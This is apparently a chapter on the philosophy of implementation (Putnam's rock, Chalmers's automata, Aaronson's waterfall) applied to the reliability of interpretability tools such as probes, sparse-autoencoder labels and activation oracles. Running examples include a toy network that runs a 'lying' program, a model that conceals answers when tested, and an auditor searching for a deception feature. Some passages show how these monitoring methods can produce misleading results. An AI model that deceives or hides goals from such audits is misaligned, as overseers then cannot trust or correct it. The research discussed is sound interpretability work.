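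A system with enough room could still meet these requirements trivially if every part kept a complete record of what all the parts contained a moment ago. Different histories would then leave different records, and we could label the records as we labelled the lists. But with three parts, each record becomes three times as long at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. Chalmers calculates that a system imitating a brain in this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He still wants to exclude such systems in principle, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

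Requiring separate parts also rules out the program for lying that the toy network supposedly ran. The weaker requirements don't exclude it, because the mapping already covers all four inputs and the outputs are right. But the program has two variables, the answer on file and D, and changing either one alone changes its printed answer. The network prints its answer from the second hidden unit alone. If each variable must have its own unit, changing the variable in the first unit never changes the network's answer, so the program doesn't fit.

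The program fits again if we allow the variables to be spread across both units in any way. The four hidden vectors can then stand for the four combinations of values, just as the clock's positions stood for combinations of X, Y and Z. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about neural networks depends on this kind of freedom.

### Objections to the combinatorial account

Chalmers bases a general theory of implementation on the combinatorial state automaton. To find out what it takes to run a Turing machine or a Pascal program, we translate it into such an automaton and apply his definition of implementing one. Sprevak accepts that the translation can preserve what a machine computes, but argues that it loses how the machine computes it.

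A Turing machine has a head that controls the computation and a tape that holds the data, but translating it into a combinatorial automaton turns both into entries in one long vector. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head has to pass over every square in between, while a component of a combinatorial automaton can depend directly on any other. The automaton could even do a long calculation in a single step, because a component's rule can be any function of the current vector. We could add these distinctions to the formalism, but Sprevak thinks that quantum computers, models of human movement and other systems would each need different and incompatible additions. Miłkowski (2011) also considers the account too narrow for explanations in the behavioural sciences.

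Chalmers had acknowledged that translation involves some arbitrary choices, such as whether writing a symbol and moving the head count as one step or two, but he thought that little depended on them. They might matter, though, to someone trying to find out which of two sorting algorithms a network runs. A translation that leaves out part of an algorithm can still be a useful test, because a network that doesn't match the translation isn't running the algorithm. Sprevak thinks it plausible that the conditions are necessary.

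He also asks what kind of relation the mapping is. If it pairs physical states with mathematical objects, it seems to require that mathematical objects exist, which is controversial. If it depends on minds, then so does computation, and we can't use computation to explain minds in non-mental terms. Sprevak notes that Chalmers excludes representation from his account because it is poorly understood, and thinks the mapping deserves the same suspicion. This is a serious worry for a theory of mind, but it doesn't make a wall more likely to pass the tests.

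Sprevak's objection to the separate regions matters more here. He first shows that we can write any state vector as a single number by using its components as the exponents of successive primes. For example, the vector 101 becomes 2¹ × 3⁰ × 5¹ = 10. Each number has only one prime factorisation, so we can always recover the vector. The combinatorial automaton and the corresponding finite-state automaton then look like the same machine in two notations, and only the requirement of independent physical parts makes one harder to implement than the other.

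Distinct regions are a poor way to define that independence, because genuine computers don't always have them. A machine could store different components as different radio frequencies in the same space. Some early computers stored data as a series of pulses travelling through the same tube of mercury, and modern computers move data around in memory while a program runs. Chalmers anticipated the memory example and suggested that a weaker form of independence might be enough. The problem is pressing for neural networks, because researchers usually look for features as directions in activation space, and many directions can involve the same units. Requiring separate units may therefore exclude variables that the network really uses, but allowing any way of spreading variables across units would let the lying program qualify again.

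Sprevak also argues that requiring distinct regions doesn't prevent trivial matches. Putnam's argument implies that each of several neighbouring regions of a rock implements any automaton we like. If we treat events at the borders as inputs and outputs, we can label the regions so that each seems to respond to the others, and together they match the combinatorial automaton.

This works for an actual run, but the match must also hold if we change one region and leave the others alone. Sprevak says that extending the construction to such cases is not hard but doesn't show how. Chalmers had argued that any construction of this kind needs every part to register the previous state of every other part, which made the records grow so fast. Until someone explains how the neighbouring regions avoid that growth, the argument doesn't show that an ordinary rock meets this requirement.

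Chalmers's 2012 position is more modest than some of the criticism suggests. He calls distinct regions a natural requirement but allows for alternatives, and he says his definition is not the last word. He also accepts that one system can run many computations, as his own computer did when it ran a text editor and a clock program at the same time. He considers the account trivial only if every system runs every computation, and he thinks it is enough that few systems run any given complex one. This answers Searle's wall objection, but it doesn't help an auditor choose between two programs that both fit her model.

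*The Swapping Constraint* proposes a restriction on which physical states can implement computational states, to help specify when two physical states non-trivially implement the same computational state. Swapping two states with the same label would not be enough to rule out the system with a clock and a dial. With the dial at 1, clock states 1 and 3 both count as A. If we move the clock from 1 to 3, it goes on to 4 instead of 2, but both count as B. To rule out this system, we would have to ask what clock states 1 and 3 have in common besides the labels we gave them and their successors.

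## Which groupings of physical states may count

Putnam's rock is in state a whenever it is in region s₁, s₃ or s₅, and those regions have nothing in common except that we chose to label each of them A. We could rule out such groupings by requiring the physical states in a group to be alike, but we would have to say how alike and in what respect, because each state of an ordinary computer also groups physical conditions that differ in many small ways.

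### How finely to describe a system

Any description of a physical system ignores differences below a certain size, called the description's grain. Putnam chose the finest possible grain, at which a rock never repeats a state.

Suppose instead that we know only the rock's temperature, which rises by a tenth of a degree a minute from 20 degrees at 12:00. A thermometer that shows only whole degrees, rounding down, reads 20 for all six minutes. That gives us one state, so no mapping can make the rock alternate between A and B. A thermometer that shows tenths gives us six states and 64 ways to label them with As and Bs, including ABABAB. With hundredths we get 60 states and 2⁶⁰ ways to label them, about a billion billion. In general, there are kᴺ ways to assign k labels to N physical states. A finer thermometer gives us more mappings to choose from, even though the rock does the same thing in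 all three cases.

We can't rule out the rock just by requiring a coarse description, because a laptop described only by the temperature of its case doesn't sort lists either. To find the sorting program we have to describe the voltages in the laptop's circuits, and a rock described in that much detail has more than enough states to map onto the program. If we say that the right level of detail for the laptop is the one at which the sorting program appears, someone defending the rock can say the same. *The Swapping Constraint* raises this objection for a switch. Each time we set the switch to "left", it is in a slightly different microphysical state, and it doesn't help to say that "left" is the right description because it fits the program.

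### A bucket that sells Coke

In the paper, Henry Ian Schiller tests his proposal on Godfrey-Smith's 2009 example of a vending machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. The machine needs three states (empty, 5 cents and 10 cents) and can release nothing, a Coke, or a Coke with 5 cents change.

We could instead drop the coins into a bucket of water. Each coin leaves the water in a new state and makes ripples that differ slightly from all the others. We add a device that detects the ripples and releases a Coke after some patterns, a Coke and change after others, and nothing after the rest. Three coins can produce 14 patterns (two after the first coin, four after the second and eight after the third), so the device needs a list with 14 entries. The bucket then takes real coins, delivers real Cokes and responds correctly to every sequence of three coins. It therefore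 meets the requirements that the mapping cover runs that didn't happen and that the inputs and outputs be of a particular physical kind.

In the bucket, the state "10 cents" covers the water after one 10-cent coin and the water after two 5-cent coins. Schiller would allow us to group two physical states only if swapping them would neither change how the system behaves nor require adjusting the equipment that connects it to its surroundings. A real vending machine meets this condition, but he argues that the bucket doesn't, because the swapped water would ripple differently and we would have to build a new detector.

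A reviewer suggested to him that two states with the same behaviour under the mapping should keep that behaviour wherever we put them, and his reply isn't obviously right. If the water's state alone determines how it will ripple, the swapped water will produce ripples that are already on the list, paired with the correct output. The bucket fails only when a swap takes it past the end of the list, as might happen if we replace water that has had one coin dropped in it with water that has had two, and then drop in two more.

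Chalmers's device with the written list passes the test. If we swap the list "1, 0, 1" for "0, 0", which we also labelled "even", the device keeps printing 0 and every later label is still correct. The lying program in the toy network also passes, because each of its four states has only one hidden vector, so there is nothing to swap.

### Natural groupings

Schiller proposes swapping as one way to specify a naturalness requirement that Chalmers had considered but left open. Godfrey-Smith had argued that we can avoid trivial matches only by restricting which physical states we may group as one computational state. Even the "empty" state of a real vending machine groups many microphysical states, so grouping is not itself the problem.

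The philosopher David Lewis generalized the idea in the 1980s. For any collection of things, however miscellaneous, there is a property that all its members have and nothing else has. Only a few of these properties, such as mass and charge, are natural, meaning that the things that share them resemble each other and have similar causal powers. The longer the definition another property needs in terms of the most natural ones, the less natural it is, and Putnam's state a would need a very long definition.

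The restriction must apply to transitions as well as states. Curtis-Trudel describes a technique from logic called push-through. Suppose a physical system has as many states as a program. We pair each physical state s with a different program state f(s), then say the system has a "transition" from s₁ to s₂ exactly when the program goes from f(s₁) to f(s₂). The match is guaranteed, even if the system never makes those transitions, because we copied them from the program.

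An objector can say that what counts as natural depends on our vocabulary. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse. Someone who grew up with these words would have to define "green" as "grue before the date and bleen afterwards", which makes green look contrived. Similarly, someone with everyday words for the rock's states a and b could find temperature contrived.

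In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares grue, from Goodman's riddle, to a programming language with the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy instead of multiplication. Most people would either change languages or define multiplication in terms of F and never think about F again. Aaronson admits that why green suits the world better than grue is a real puzzle, but he thinks it is more about the world than about our concepts. This seems a fair answer for the rock, because the states a and b don't help predict anything after 12:06.

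A more serious worry is that physical resemblance may be the wrong standard for programs. In an example Schiller takes from Sprevak, a logic gate made of silicon has little physically in common with one made of tin cans and string, yet we want to say both can do the same job. Godfrey-Smith points out that functionalists often want a permissive standard for this reason. Schiller responds by requiring similarity only among the states of a single system, which leaves open what makes two different machines run the same program.

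Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, get the grouping from the system's own behaviour. They require every group of states to make a difference to how the system responds when something disturbs it. Their simplest version leaves an observer no choice about the groups. Write bₓ(w) for the output a system gives if it starts in internal state x and receives the sequence of inputs w. Then:

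x and y belong together if and only if bₓ(w) = b_y(w) for every sequence w.

The device with the list always prints 0, so all its lists fall into one group, and the division into odd and even is one we impose. The toy network's four hidden vectors fall into two groups, those that lead to "no" and those that lead to "yes". The labels "honest" and "deceptive" each apply to vectors in both groups.

This version also ignores how a system arrives at its outputs. It assigns the same groups to a calculation and a lookup table whose outputs always match, which is close to the behaviourism that Putnam thought functionalism would collapse into. Kanai and Ma therefore add measurements and interventions inside the system, and use a theory of the phenomenon being studied, such as a theory of consciousness, to decide which ones matter. An opponent will object that this makes the grouping depend on the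 observer's interests again. Kanai and Ma hold that the theory only helps us identify a structure the system already has. That reply is more convincing if a researcher chooses the measurements before looking for the program.

### What the parts are for

Another way to restrict the grouping is to ask what a system's parts are supposed to do. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation does this, drawing on a wider movement in the philosophy of science known as the "new mechanists". Godfrey-Smith's *Reduction in Real Life* describes their view of biology. On this view, biologists explain how cells make proteins, or how signals cross from one neuron to the next, by showing how organized parts with certain capacities produce the process, with little use of general laws.

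On Piccinini's account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. The vehicles must be medium-independent, meaning the rule depends only on certain differences between them, such as high versus low, not on what they are made of.

The parts of the mechanism then determine the grouping. A modern chip distinguishes a low state near 0 volts from a high state around 2 or 3 volts. Two slightly different high voltages belong together because the next gate in the circuit responds to both in the same way, and doing so is its function. No part of Searle's wall has the function of sorting molecular movements into the states of WordStar.

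The mechanistic account also allows for mistakes. If a pocket calculator prints 5 for 2 + 2, a mechanist can say that it failed to do what it is for, whereas on the simple mapping account it has perfectly run some other program.

The mechanism still doesn't determine which state means 1. Curtis-Trudel considers a gate that outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and otherwise outputs 0. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means 1, and OR if 5 volts means 0. Which it means has to be set by convention, but the choice is only between two descriptions of one grouping, which is far less freedom than Putnam had.

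Critics object that functions aren't part of physics. Physics describes what a thing does, while its function is what it ought to do, and an artefact's function seems to depend on whoever designed or uses it. Searle could accept all of this. Defenders usually reply that in organisms a part's function comes from what it contributes to the organism's survival, as a heart does by pumping, and that this doesn't depend on an observer. They can accept that a laptop's function depends on people, because wanting a wall to run WordStar doesn't give the wall parts that can run it.

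The function of a hidden unit in a neural network is harder to identify, since no engineer gave it one. A mechanist might argue that training plays the role of natural selection, because it keeps weight changes that reduce the network's errors. If so, the untrained toy network has no such functions and, on the mechanist's account, does not run a program for lying.

### What the mapping costs

Aaronson asks how much work it takes to use the mapping, rather than restricting which physical states may count. His example is a waterfall. If the laws of physics are reversible, different initial states of the waterfall lead to different final states. Suppose n different initial states, s₁ to sₙ, lead to the final states t₁ to tₙ. If we label each sᵢ with the number i and each tᵢ with σ(i), where σ is any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to n, the waterfall computes σ. The numbers could stand for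 anything, including chess positions and good replies to them.

But to write those labels, we already need to know σ(i), the move we wanted the waterfall to compute. Aaronson therefore imagines using the waterfall to play chess. We encode the position as an initial state, let the water fall and decode a move from the final state. We can then compare how much computation it takes to choose a move with the waterfall and without it.

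- With the waterfall: the work of encoding the position plus the work of decoding the move.
- Without it: the work of choosing an equally good move ourselves.

The waterfall contributes something only if encoding a chess position in it and reading out a move takes clearly less work than finding a good move without it. A chess computer easily meets this condition, because typing in a position and reading the screen takes far less work than finding a good move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that can consult the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't, with similar demands on time and memory. He hasn't proved this, and says we can't be sure without detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls, but it is hard to see how the waterfall would reduce the work.

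The bucket that sells Coke is a less extreme case, because its ripples record the earlier coins and the detector needs no memory of its own. But for 20 coins the detector would need a list of more than two million patterns, while an ordinary vending machine handles any number of coins with three states and six rules.

Aaronson anticipates the objection that his argument is circular because it assumes a "reasonable" way of writing down the waterfall's states, one that doesn't already contain the chess moves. He replies that every computational problem comes with a similar assumption. Finding the prime factors of a number would be trivial if we always wrote numbers as lists of their prime factors, but that wouldn't show that factoring is easy. He considers his test independent of any observer. That may be slightly too strong, since somebody has to choose the task and judge which encodings are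 reasonable. Once those choices are made, which method takes less computation doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

The comparison is less useful for easy tasks. Reading the output of an AND gate takes about as much effort as working out AND ourselves, so the gate seems to contribute nothing. Aaronson describes a similar problem in complexity theory and a solution that helps here. Theorists wanted to define the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size). They counted a problem as one of the hardest if a program given its answers could solve all the others. But if that program may itself run for polynomial time, every problem qualifies, because the program can solve the others without those answers. Theorists therefore allow only weaker programs, such as those whose working memory grows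 with the logarithm of the input's size.

Aaronson concludes that we can meaningfully call a waterfall's computation equivalent to chess only if we can show the equivalence by means too weak to solve either problem. The AND gate meets this standard because a mapping that may only rename one voltage at a time can't compute AND, so if the answers are right, the gate produced them. A linear probe is weak enough to use as a test of the "deceptive" column, since it can't compare the file with the draft by itself. The column fails because the probe can't read that label off the toy network.

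The test has a large gap for our purposes because it measures only what a system achieves. A chess computer passes no matter which algorithm it uses, so an auditor would have to apply the test again to each internal variable she claims to have found.

### Leaving the mapping free

Some philosophers, including Schweizer, think that all these restrictions answer the wrong question. Schweizer accepts that the bucket runs the brain's program and denies only that this would give it a mind. In his view, the assumption that the right program is enough for a mind has no parallel elsewhere in science. Geologists have no simple sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain, so he sees no reason to expect one for being a mind.

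He also denies that any description of a physical system is privileged. A spring-driven clock keeps time. It is also a thermometer, because the motion of its molecules follows the air temperature, and it may make a good doorstop. Which description we use depends on what we want to explain.

Schweizer still limits which mappings a scientist may use. To explain how people use language, he says, the inputs and outputs must be actual speech, and the internal states must follow the causal pathways that neuroscientists find between them. If the program goes into a certain state next, the brain must go into the matching neural state, which we can check. Most of the restrictions therefore return as standards for a good explanation instead of conditions for computing. They also address the worry that an unrestricted mapping lets every set of internal steps fit. But he has to give up the idea that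 there is a deeper fact about which program a brain really runs. On his view, we can only ask which mapping predicts well for a given purpose, and to what degree.

Curtis-Trudel also declines to restrict the mapping in general, and argues by analogy with counting. Gottlob Frege observed that if you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for "the number", they can't answer until they know what to count. The same pile is 52 cards or one pack, and you can get almost any number by counting half-cards and thirds of cards. This doesn't make counting trivial, because the question "how many cards?" has one right answer.

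For a computer, the equivalent of "cards" is what he calls a labelling scheme, which groups microphysical states into types and assigns values to those types. A system runs a program only relative to such a scheme. Putnam's recipe needs a new scheme for every automaton. If we keep the scheme that makes the rock go through ABABAB, the claim that it goes through AABBAA over the same six minutes is false.

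Curtis-Trudel thinks that even the rock's labels support predictions, since a rock now in B will next be in A under the alternating scheme. But that holds only for the six minutes we used to draw up the labels. His case is stronger where researchers have independent reasons for a scheme. Chip designers group voltages into ranges that their circuits can reliably distinguish, and neuroscientists group brain states by features such as neurons' firing rates. A rock computes nothing under the neuroscientists' scheme, because it has no neurons.

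He doubts that any informative general rule exists for choosing a scheme, and he admits that researchers who use different schemes may occasionally talk past each other. If critics object that this makes computation depend on our interests, he can reply that we choose the question according to our interests but the system determines the answer, as with the cards.

How well this defence works for a neural network depends on when the researcher fixes her labelling. If she trains a probe, freezes it and then applies it to new inputs, she may find out that her labelling was wrong. But a researcher who searches for a new alignment map for every algorithm she tries is relabelling the states for each program, as Putnam did.

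## Probes and feature labels that succeed on almost anything

When a frozen probe does well on inputs that played no part in its training, hindsight alone can't explain its success, though it could explain the mapping in Putnam's rock example. But the probe itself or the inputs may explain more of that success than anything the network learned. The labels that researchers give to sparse-autoencoder features have a similar weakness.

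### How a probe can do the work itself

Suppose a layer gives different activations for different inputs. Write h = f(x) for the layer's activations on input x, and g(x) for any property of the input. We can then define a probe

p(h) = g(f⁻¹(h))

which recovers the input from the activations and works out the property from there. This probe is right about every input, including those nobody has tried, and it is right whichever property we choose.

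The toy network shows how this happens. From the two hidden activations, u and v, we can solve for the answer on file and the draft:

a = (0.6(u − 0.5) + 0.3(v − 0.2)) / 0.27

b = (0.4(v − 0.2) − 0.1(u − 0.5)) / 0.27

A probe that computes a and b and outputs "deceptive" when they are far apart classifies all four rows correctly. Unlike the handwritten column, it also works on a slightly smudged file coded as 0.9. But the probe, not the network, compares the file with the draft.

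With a language model, the property can be arbitrarily complex. A probe that reconstructs the prompt and passes it to a second language model could detect whether the prompt is in French, or whether White is winning the chess game it describes.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the point in terms of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If P is the property, X the input and H the activations, then

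I(P; H) ≤ I(P; X)

because a layer can lose information about its input but can't add any. The two sides are equal if different inputs always give different activations. In the toy network, if the four inputs are equally likely, the hidden layer carries one full bit about whether file and draft disagree.

Researchers had usually preferred simple probes, so that the probe would not learn the task by itself. But Pimentel and colleagues argued that we should measure how much information a layer carries with the best probe we can find, since a weaker one gives a worse underestimate.

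The argument is correct, but it means that the amount of information is a poor guide to what a network has learned. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many properties they could extract from language models, such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. Any layer that represents different sentences differently must contain all of this information. The researchers could still discover whether a network had made a property easy to extract, but they needed some way to discount the probe's own contribution.

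### Random labels and description length

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure directly how much a probe learns by itself. Their main example was tagging words with parts of speech. They also made a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always get tag 17. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which tag.

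They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both got about 97% of the real tags right. On the random tags, the linear probe got about 71% and the hidden-layer probe about 93%, so their selectivities were roughly 26 points and 4 or 5 points respectively. Judged only on the real tags, the two probes would have seemed equally good evidence.

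We can't choose a probe by selectivity alone, though. A very weak probe can be selective and still miss a property that the network stores in a form the probe can't read. Differences in selectivity between layers are also hard to interpret. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first, but more selective. That might mean the second layer represents parts of speech more clearly, or only that it makes individual words harder to identify, which would reduce accuracy more on the control task.

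Another limitation of random tags is that they penalise a probe for memorising but not for calculating. The probe that solves for a and b and compares them needs only a few weights, so it could not memorise random tags for thousands of prompts. It would therefore look highly selective, even though it does the comparison itself.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of learning. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends a first batch without any help. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next, retraining as they go. If there are K possible labels and n₁ of them in the first batch, the total length is

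L = n₁ log₂ K + Σ log₂(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label for example i, and the sum covers every example after the first batch.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which would take 1,000 bits to send without a probe. If the probe learns enough from the first 100 labels to give each later correct label a probability of 0.95, the message takes 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. If it needs 500 labels to reach that level, the message takes 537 bits. The probe ends up equally accurate in both cases, but the property is much easier to extract in the first.

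Voita and Titov found that probe accuracy was not substantially higher for trained networks than for randomly initialised ones, and could be similar for real and random labels. Description length was more informative, but it still depends on the kind of probe. A property that takes few examples to learn with one hidden layer may be impossible to learn without one, and the method gives no way to decide which of these results reflects the network. It also sets no length below which a property counts as encoded. The method works best for comparing two networks, or two layers, with the same kind of probe.

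### How an autoencoder's features get their labels

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid these problems, since nobody chooses the property in advance. In symbols, an autoencoder approximates each vector of activations x as follows:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The learned directions d are the same for every input, and only the coefficients z change. There are usually many more directions than units in the layer. In the standard version, training minimises

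‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

The directions that do best by this measure aren't guaranteed to be the ones the network uses, though researchers hope they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

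The standard objective may favour merging features that are always active together. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and both are always active with strength c. Using two directions incurs a penalty of 2c. A single direction of length 1 halfway between them gives the same vector with a coefficient of about 1.41c, so the penalty is lower. If a model in the training data always mentioned being tested when it concealed an answer, one direction could cover both, and a labeller could reasonably name it after either.

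Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure to write and score feature labels in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, they show GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that activate it most and ask for a short description. A separate copy of the model is then given the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The label's score is the fraction of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5.

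This is a real test, because a label that fits only the original 15 passages will score badly. But the passages that don't activate the feature are random text, so a label can score well without being precise. If a feature responds to French legal documents, the labels "French" and "legal documents" will each separate most of its passages from random ones.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

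Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of labelling to networks with random weights. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the ordinary model and on three random versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, but one of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens (words or pieces of words) at the input.

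They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test the labels. In the main test, they gave Llama passages with certain tokens marked, and it predicted whether the feature was active on those tokens.

On the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider on the smallest model, where random networks did relatively badly. The label score also depended little on the quality of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues tried an autoencoder with only twice as many features as the layer has units, and only four features active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than their usual autoencoders, but its labels scored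 about as well.

The labels for the random networks may still be true. Language is sparse, since any given word is absent from most text, and a random network can preserve this sparsity. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero coefficients, then multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same coefficients. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may also increase the sparsity, though they leave open which effect matters more in practice.

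Some of the labels are still odd. One feature, in the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training, was active on the word "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and Asics running shoes. Its label begins with "Nouns denoting people who train others" and later mentions units of measurement. Another feature, in a model with entirely random weights, responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label describes people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Someone who saw only that label would think the network had a concept of authority, when the feature was responding to a string of letters.

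Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores don't show. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, most features responded to one token or a few, and labels tended to score worse for features that were more spread out. In the trained networks, features became more spread out in later layers, and some of these had accurate labels. A random network can easily have a feature for a single word such as "trainers", but these results suggest that a feature for a concept that can be expressed in many different ways requires training.

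Earlier work had also found larger differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues mention that Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained one-layer models from random ones by their label scores, which fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare in the way a word is, so a random network gets less help from the input. Their evidence comes from one family of models, and they claim only that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found learned features.

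### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Most of their tests used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with 73,728 features. In one version the directions d stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the weights that determine when each feature is active stayed random. A "soft-frozen" version could adjust its directions, but only while each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

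The random version scored close to a fully trained autoencoder. Its feature labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained one. In a test of how well a single feature picks out a concept such as sentiment, it scored 0.69 against 0.72. In a causal test, the experimenters changed the features active on "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan but still give French as its language. The random version scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

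Korznikov and colleagues think this happens partly because there are so many features. With tens of thousands of them, some will match a given concept by chance. Searle made the same argument about the molecules in a wall, but here it has experimental support. A researcher who searches 73,728 directions for the one that best predicts sentiment has a lot of freedom, even if each direction is fixed.

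However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because it can still learn a great deal in training. Gemma's layer has 2,304 units, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of around 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a completely different direction that training has found.

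The stricter versions did worse on some tests. A fully trained autoencoder of one type captured 85% of the variation in the activations, the soft-frozen version 79%, and the two versions with entirely frozen parts 58% and 60%. On the causal test, the versions with entirely frozen parts scored 0.57 to 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones. But on the test for single concepts, completely random directions scored 0.70 in one setting, matching trained ones. So that test provides the weakest evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

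Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data and found that an autoencoder can reconstruct the data well while recovering almost none of the directions used to build it. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example. When every direction was equally common, one widely used kind of autoencoder captured about two-thirds of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another kind recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as features of language are, the second kind recovered 43% and the other three kinds they tested recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

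### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, and the two differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of one with those of the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, first comparing the weights that detect each feature and then the directions each feature contributes. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

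The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. The unshared features were not all noise. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865, even though the feature's closest match in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated to it.

The problem here is mainly that one network has several descriptions, because the experiment doesn't compare it with any other network. Those descriptions may be compatible. If a network has a million features and each autoencoder finds a different selection of them, every label could be correct. In that case, an auditor who found no feature for deception would have to train more autoencoders with different seeds.

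Paulo and Belrose tested this to some extent by training nine autoencoders with different random seeds. On average, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that trend continues, some features will always appear in only one run, which is hard to explain if every run finds features from the same fixed set. They prefer to treat an autoencoder's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the network uses.

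The instability depends on the method. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased as the number of features grew. Earlier researchers, using smaller autoencoders of an older design on GPT-2, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirm that the older design is more stable. But stable features can still be wrong, because if the objective favours merging two features that always occur together, every seed may merge them.

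### What a random baseline can rule out

Each of these comparisons randomises something different, so each excludes a different explanation of a good score.

| What is random | What a clear win rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | The probe memorised which label goes with which input | The probe calculates the property itself |
| The network's weights | The inputs and the network's architecture are enough for the score | Another label fits the trained network equally well |
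| The autoencoder's directions | A large enough set of arbitrary directions would do as well | The learned directions blend or split the network's own features |

A probe's accuracy is harder to interpret when it is the same on a trained and a random network than when it is higher on the trained one. If a probe detects French equally well in both, its accuracy is not evidence about what training did, but the probe can still be useful for finding French prompts.

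The average score of 100 features can be the same for a trained network and a random one even if only the trained one has a feature for deception. To support a claim about that feature, the auditor should run the same search on both networks and compare the best candidates from each.

### Describing activations in sentences

A feature label names a concept, which is often not enough information for an auditor. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, a system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The auditor would also need to know whether the system treats a harmful outcome as a goal or only as a possibility. Recent methods therefore train language models to describe activations in whole sentences.

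*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, a model that has learned to play Taboo must lead the user to a secret word, "tree", without saying it. From the model's activations, the oracle identifies both the goal and the word.

An oracle like this is an extremely powerful probe. Like the imaginary probe with a second language model, it can reconstruct the prompt and answer from the text. It can also fill in facts from its own training. Either way, we could get a fluent and correct answer but learn nothing about the other model beyond what it was reading.

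Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both possibilities. They first took questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate such methods, such as what a country's currency is or which sport an athlete plays. A version of Llama trained to read activations averaged 64% correct. The same model without that training also got 64% when it read the original text instead of the activations. With another model, Ministral, accuracy was 68% from the text alone and 61% from activations.

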